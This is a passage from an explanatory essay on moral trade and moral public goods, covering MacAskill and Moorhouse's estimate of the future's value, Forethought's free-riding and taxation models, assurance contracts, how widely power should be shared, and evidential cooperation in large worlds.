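The essay concludes from this that preventing threats would help on most of the views it considers, so it may be worth doing even if it requires large sacrifices. It also concludes that some views can be satisfied with a small share of resources, so people who hold other views would give up very little by accommodating them. Someone unsure which view is right could support both policies. Neither policy would help much on the views in the last two rows, on which a single well-run galaxy is a tiny part of what people could have had.

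### Fewer rulers and more bans

Trade can't help a moral view if nobody with power holds it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore worry about power being concentrated among a few people. A reader, OscarD, pointed out that a small ruling group is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of people with good values. Concentrating power would then make the outcome more variable, but wouldn't necessarily make good values rarer among the powerful on average. This variability is bad if a small share of power is enough for people with good values to achieve most of what they want.

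Suppose 10% of people share a view and hold a tenth of the power. If their view is easy to satisfy, they may get 90% of what they want by trading. If one randomly chosen person ruled everyone instead, the group would have a 10% chance of getting everything it wants and a 90% chance of getting perhaps nothing, for an average of 10%. But if the group values every galaxy equally and can make no useful trades, it gets 10% on average either way.

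MacAskill agreed with OscarD's point, but he acknowledged an uncomfortable side to it in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the essay series. A reader there had argued that competition between people, companies and countries has done a great deal of good, and that a single all-powerful authority might make survival more likely but the future worse. MacAskill replied that people usually fear autocracy because the wrong person might be in charge, but that if value grows in proportion to resources, some chance of a near-best outcome beyond the solar system could be better than a guarantee of an acceptable one. He still leans towards liberalism and decentralised power, but feels torn.

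The calculation with a random ruler overstates how well autocracy would do, because rulers aren't chosen at random. As OscarD noted, people who seek power tend to have worse values than average. Moorhouse suggested that having more parties could also allow each to gain more from trade, even on views that value every extra unit equally. But he added that more parties might produce more of whatever a view considers bad.

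Majority rule can block trade even when power is widely shared. Most rich countries ban the sale of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value much but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future majority might similarly ban the best experiences anyone could have, because it had no interest in them. The minority could offer to pay for an exception, but only if the rules allowed such deals. The majority could also use its power to forbid things to stop people from carrying out threats, so a good system would have to ban threats without banning everything the majority finds strange or distasteful.

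Trade could also fail if competition determines the future before anyone can bargain over it, if false but persuasive ideas spread too widely, or if early decisions rule out the best options.

### An estimate of 5–10%

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after further analysis. This is a personal judgement that excludes the risk of futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. It rests mainly on the hope that some people will reach the right values and trade with the rest. It remains low because threats, concentrated power or values that take a lot of resources to satisfy may leave people with the right values little to gain from trade.

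The estimate is an average, so a typical future might not achieve 5–10% of the possible value. For example, a one-in-ten chance of achieving 70%, with almost nothing otherwise, would average about 7%.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, objects that if the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, we might expect it to achieve only about 10<sup>−20</sup> of what is possible. But even if most futures were that bad, a 5% chance that people would get nearly all the factors right would bring the average close to 5% of what is possible.

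The review also objects that moral trade matters only under very specific conditions, where some people, but not everyone, hold the correct view and have significant power. The first condition doesn't seem so specific, since it excludes only the cases where everyone or no one is right. The second is a stronger objection to relying on trade for views that value every extra unit of resources equally, because what those views achieve depends heavily on how much power their supporters have, while more easily satisfied views need much less.

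A stronger criticism in the review is that the series' simple models leave out futures worse than nothing. People might spread suffering wildlife through space or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds even if nobody makes threats. MacAskill expects digital minds to outnumber wild animals so heavily that wildlife would matter little to the total, but that makes the treatment of digital minds even more important.

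If the estimate is roughly right, improving the future could matter more than ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives achieves 10% of its possible value. Preventing every catastrophe would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of the best possible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. Nobody knows how to do either, and MacAskill accepts that progress on the second may be much harder.

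These percentages can make a good future sound bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse calls this a "missing mood". Even a future only a hundred-thousandth as valuable as the best one could be vastly better than the world today, and its joy, freedom and discoveries would be just as real.

Another participant in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether people should aim at it, since by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account they will probably miss. The participant suggested that it might be better to make society more reliable at improving itself and settle for a future that is very good and easier to reach. MacAskill's own proposal is fairly close to this. He favours what he calls "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and people make important decisions after careful reflection.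 He doesn't want anyone to commit to a particular ideal now. The remaining disagreement is about when to stop, because a society content with a very good future might allow irreversible choices that one still hoping for the best would put off.

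## Why might everyone fail to pay for what everyone values?

If everyone wants as many galaxies as possible, each for a different purpose, they gain little by trading. But they may also share a weak preference, for example that strangers in distant galaxies should have happy lives. If enough people share it, they can all gain by putting their resources toward it instead of their private purposes.

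*Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, Forethought, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with a private project, such as simulated copies of themselves, or with something everyone values, such as societies of flourishing people. Each person values their own private project a thousand times as much as the shared good, and places no value on other people's private projects.

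Suppose a million people each control one galaxy. Each person values a galaxy devoted to the shared good at 1 and a galaxy devoted to their own project at 1,000. If they act independently, each chooses their own project and gets 1,000. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better by their own standards. But each would do slightly better still by keeping their own project while everyone else switched, because they would then get 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. Economists call this free riding, and if everyone tries it, the result is a bargaining failure.

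A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman wrote of poverty in 1962 that he benefited equally "whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020), the blog post that gave such goods their name, describes an imaginary kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Suppose each noble is 10,000 times richer than a peasant, so that a coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good, and that each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants put together. Each noble then cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving away a coin is worth only a hundredth as much to them as keeping it. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants, the 1,000 coins the peasants receive are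 worth ten times as much to each noble as the coin they lost.

### Ten billion people with $10,000 each

Forethought's more detailed model adds basic goods, such as food and shelter. The more of these people have, the less they value any additional amount. In the model, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in all. If someone spends x dollars on basic goods and y on private projects, and the whole world spends g on the shared good, that person's utility is √x + 0.025y + 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>g.

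When people act alone, each compares how much one more dollar would add to their own utility in each use. A dollar spent on basic goods adds 1/(2√x), which falls as spending x rises and reaches 0.025 at $400. A dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025. Each person therefore spends $400 on basic goods and the other $9,600 on private projects. Nobody contributes to the shared good, because a dollar given to it adds only one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on private projects. Everyone's utility is 20 + 240 = 260.

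Now suppose an agreement makes everyone contribute the same amount. Each dollar a person contributes then puts $10 billion into the shared good, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. This is twice what a private project would add, and more than basic goods would add once someone has spent $100 on them. Each person therefore spends $100 on basic goods and contributes $9,900, and everyone's utility rises to 10 + 495 = 505.

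| | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing | 260 each |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion | 505 each |
| A single ruler who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing | 2.5 trillion for the ruler |

The ruler funds none of the shared good because nobody else has money to add to the ruler's contribution. Each dollar the ruler gives buys only a dollar's worth of the shared good, so the ruler always prefers to spend it on private projects. No alternative would suit the ruler better, so this isn't a bargaining failure, but it's a poor result for anyone else who values the shared good.

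Forethought suggests that how altruistic people are may not matter much if they can act together and all care at least a little. In the model, this holds only if the value people place on the shared good is above a threshold. If they valued it ten times as much, they would spend $99.99 trillion on it instead of $99 trillion. But if they valued it at 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per dollar instead of 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, acting together would add only 0.02 per dollar, less than private projects do, so they would spend nothing on it.

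### Taxes and social pressure

Someone who kept all their money while everyone else contributed would have a utility of 260 + 495 = 755, well above the 505 they would get by paying their share. Governments deal with this temptation by taxing people. A voter can support a tax of $9,900 without offering to pay alone, because they pay only if the tax passes and everyone else pays too.

Forethought considers taxation the best method available, but acknowledges that a majority may refuse to fund what a minority values, and that people have to pay for things they don't care about. In the model, the tax would reduce the utility of someone with no interest in the shared good from 260 to 10. Christiano is willing to let the most selfish people "lose out a little bit", but he has in mind redistribution of around 50%, whereas the tax in the model is 99%.

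Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in small communities. Forethought doubts it would work among more than a few hundred or a few thousand people. Norms also develop without much planning, so people may enforce arbitrary goals or punish each other too harshly, and they can't easily renegotiate the terms.

*Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a more exact norm, under which people give 100 times what they would personally gain if the good received 1% more funding. In the model, raising the $99 trillion by 1% would add 4.95 to each person's utility. Their last dollar of basic goods added 0.05, so that gain is worth about $99 to them. The norm therefore has them give $9,900, the amount they would have agreed to. Newcomers who ignored the norm couldn't leave the original community worse off, but each member could still get 755 by ignoring the norm too.

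### Why contracts don't stop free riding

A voluntary contract wouldn't force anyone to pay for things they don't value. For some public goods, sellers can exclude people who refuse to pay. Harbour fees may once have funded lighthouses, for example, so ships that used the harbour helped pay for the light. Sellers can't exclude anyone from a moral public good, such as the existence of happy lives, because once those lives exist, everyone who wanted them to exist has what they wanted, whether or not they paid.

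Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But the deal can then fail because one person is stubborn or confused, or because the organisers included someone they wrongly thought valued the good.

A contract that requires only 90% of the signatures can survive some refusals, but then people may hope to be among those who refuse. Forethought gives an example with 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 and the shared good receives $900, which is worth $9 to everyone, including those who didn't sign. (To keep the model simple, any contributions above $900 are wasted.)

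A person gains $8 by signing the contract if exactly 899 others sign, but loses $1 if 900 or more others do, because the contract would have gone through anyway. With fewer than 899 others, signing makes no difference. If everyone signs with the same probability, the expected gain and loss from signing are equal when that probability is about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time, although everyone would be $8 better off if all signed.

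This calculation leaves out equilibria in which 900 particular people sign and the other 100 don't. None of the 900 would withdraw, because that would cancel the deal, and none of the 100 would gain by joining. But the group would have to settle which 100 people got to stay out. Each person would have a reason to refuse early and publicly, just as A and B each had a reason to lock in a demand for 60.

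Larger groups can do better if the gains are big enough. With 100 million people who value a dollar of the shared good at a tenth of a cent, a 90% contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, each would still receive a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1, yet the paper's own equation implies that the contract would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. (The text gives 0.001%, apparently a slip.)

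Other arrangements have similar weaknesses. Organisers can promise signatories a small payment if the contract fails, but people are still just as tempted to let others pay if it succeeds. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but somebody has to supply the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that no voluntary scheme of certain one-off kinds can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good that nobody can be excluded from. Arrangements with several rounds, in which people could see who had already paid, might work better, but Forethought has studied them less.

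A shared good could go unfunded even if more capable AI systems could read everyone's preferences and write unbreakable contracts. The systems could offer a contract to exactly those people who would gain from it, to take effect only if everyone signed, and all of them would sign. But anyone who saw this coming could rewrite their own mind to stop caring about the good. The AI systems would then leave them out, and others would pay for what they had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay.

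The organisers could respond by promising to require a signature from everyone who had *ever* cared. A person who stopped caring would then refuse to sign, which would cancel the deal. That outcome would be bad by their original values, so they would have a reason not to stop caring. But people might stop caring before the organisers made this promise, so each side would try to commit first. Few people today would erase a moral conviction to save money, but AI systems that could edit their own goals might find it easier.

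### How widely should power be shared?

Paying for shared goods takes many contributors and a way to make them contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number, that can collect taxes.

The 10-billion-person model shows why having several governments can be a problem. Suppose the world consists of three equally large countries that set their taxes independently. A one-dollar tax on each citizen of one country raises only $3.3 billion, which adds 0.017 to each taxpayer's utility. Private projects add more, so no country funds the shared good. They would need a treaty to fund it, but each would prefer to let the other two pay.

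Christiano sees a milder version of this in foreign aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country might send 10% of its redistributed money abroad, even though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a follow-up essay from April 2026, estimates how many people need to hold power. If each values a dollar of the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar of private spending, a deal needs at least 1/m of them. The essay guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, ten powerholders would be enough one time in six, a thousand would be enough half the time, and a million would always be enough. Going from a million to ten billion would add nothing. (In the 10-billion-person model m is one in 5 billion, far below this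 range.)

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy what the others value. If one person in a million wanted this, a group of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million would have a 63% chance. This would matter only if one person could do that much damage, which is unlikely according to the essay. Its calculations put the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to a million. According to the essay, the true figure is probably higher because the calculations leave out how unfair it is to concentrate power and what kind of people tend to seize it. If these guesses are roughly right, a coup by a handful of people would do much more harm than a gradual rise in inequality.

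### If people want something else

All these results depend on what people's preferences are like. In the models so far, people never tire of private projects. Suppose instead that each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. Take 100 people with 100 units of resources each, whose utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is their private spending and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. Forethought's equations then give:

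| | Spent on the shared good, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 people acting alone | 1 |
| A single ruler | 99 |
| 100 people acting together | 5,000 |

Here a single ruler does more for the shared good than a hundred people who can't cooperate, because one person runs out of attractive private uses for money sooner than a hundred do. Spreading power without giving people a way to act together would therefore make matters worse.

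A ruler can even spend more on a shared good than a group that acts together. Suppose 50 people share 1,000 units, and each has no use for more than one unit of private goods. If each would rather keep that unit than have everyone give theirs to the shared good, they will use 50 units privately and spend 950 on the shared good. A ruler with the same preferences who controlled all 1,000 units would use one privately and spend 999 on the shared good.

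Other people may set aside a fixed share of their budget for good causes. If everyone gives 5%, the shared good gets $5 trillion of the $100 trillion whether one person owns everything or 10 billion people do, and nobody gives more when an agreement multiplies what each dollar achieves. Forethought thinks many people behave like this today, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they had believed. Such a person can be modeled as two bargainers, one selfish and one altruistic, who have agreed on how to divide the budget. In the simplest version of this model, the altruistic bargainer cares about how much this person gives, not how much of the good exists, so there is no public good to underfund.

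Forethought still expects open-ended preferences to determine most spending once people are very rich. This seems plausible, but it's a guess about people with resources and technology that nobody has yet.

Published criticism of the 2026 paper is scarce, but readers of Christiano's post raised objections that apply to both. One doubted that real people are just altruistic enough to support redistribution but never altruistic enough to give anything on their own. Altruism varies, so some people will give without a tax, though that alone doesn't mean they will give enough. Another reader asked why governments work together on pollution, disease and arms control but apparently not on foreign aid. The World Bank and a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their income are partial exceptions. Another suggestion was that donors mostly want to be seen, or at least see themselves, as good people.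 Such donors would have little reason to give more just because others had agreed to do the same.

### Distant agents who think alike

Forethought also proposes a way to fund shared goods without any government. Suppose someone plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of themselves in another room. The two reason identically, so if one cooperates, the other will too. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the value of a choice depends partly on what it reveals about the rest of the world, including the copy. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither player's choice affects the other's.

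Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld proposed in 2017, extends this reasoning to strangers. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains vast numbers of people, aliens and AI systems that make decisions in similar ways but are too far apart to communicate. Someone who funds the shared good gets evidence that many of these agents do the same, while someone who funds a private project gets evidence that the others fund their own private projects, most of which are worthless to anyone else. This removes the incentive to free ride and gives even a single ruler of Earth a reason to fund the shared good.

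The strength of that reason depends on how many of these agents share the ruler's general values and how many also share the ruler's private ones. Suppose a million agents value the shared good, and 100 of them also value the same private project. Choosing the shared good then brings a million contributions instead of 100, or 10,000 times as many, which is enough to persuade a ruler who values the private project 1,000 times as much. But each agent should count only in proportion to how closely its decisions match the ruler's. If the match is perfect for the 100 and only 1% for the rest, the factor falls to about 101, which is not enough. If the ruler's only private aim is personal consumption, no one else shares it, and in a large enough universe even weak matches could be enough to favor the shared good.

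DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that an agent's decisions plausibly match those of agents who share its values much more closely than those of other agents, which would keep the factor small. Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) makes a similar case, though Buhler no longer stands by all of it. Buhler points out that one person may respond differently to the same fact depending on their mood or on who mentions it, so a close match with a very different mind would be surprising. Buhler also argues that the agents that do match will mostly share the person's values or have values that nobody can predict. The Forethought paper's authors disagree about how closely people's private values are linked to how they make decisions.

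Even agents that want to cooperate must find the same compromise without talking to each other. *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this as a bargaining problem, and doing so requires assumptions about what distant agents would do without a deal. Evidential cooperation might remove the temptation to free ride, but it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on facts about distant minds that nobody can check.

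### Agreeing on the wrong thing

People who work together get more of whatever they agree on, even if it isn't worth having. They might decide to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave most of space untouched. If they left space untouched, someone who values happy lives might wish the group had never agreed, because $96 trillion of private projects would probably include some happy people, while $99 trillion of empty space would include none. Forethought expects coordination to do more good than harm overall, because people's values are rarely direct opposites.

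Groups may also settle on something narrower than what everyone values. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of private spending at 1, a unit that benefits the nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universally shared good at 0.0001. If 1 billion fellow nationalists each give a unit to the nation, the nationalist values the result at 10 million. If all 10 billion people each give a unit to the universal good, the nationalist values that at only 1 million, and so prefers the smaller deal. A good that all humans value could also be too narrow, if other kinds of minds could live much happier lives with the same resources.

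A group with a common goal is also easier to threaten, because one threat can target something all its members dislike. Forethought thinks such a group would still gain overall by its own standards, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering might lose more from the threats than they gain from the shared good.
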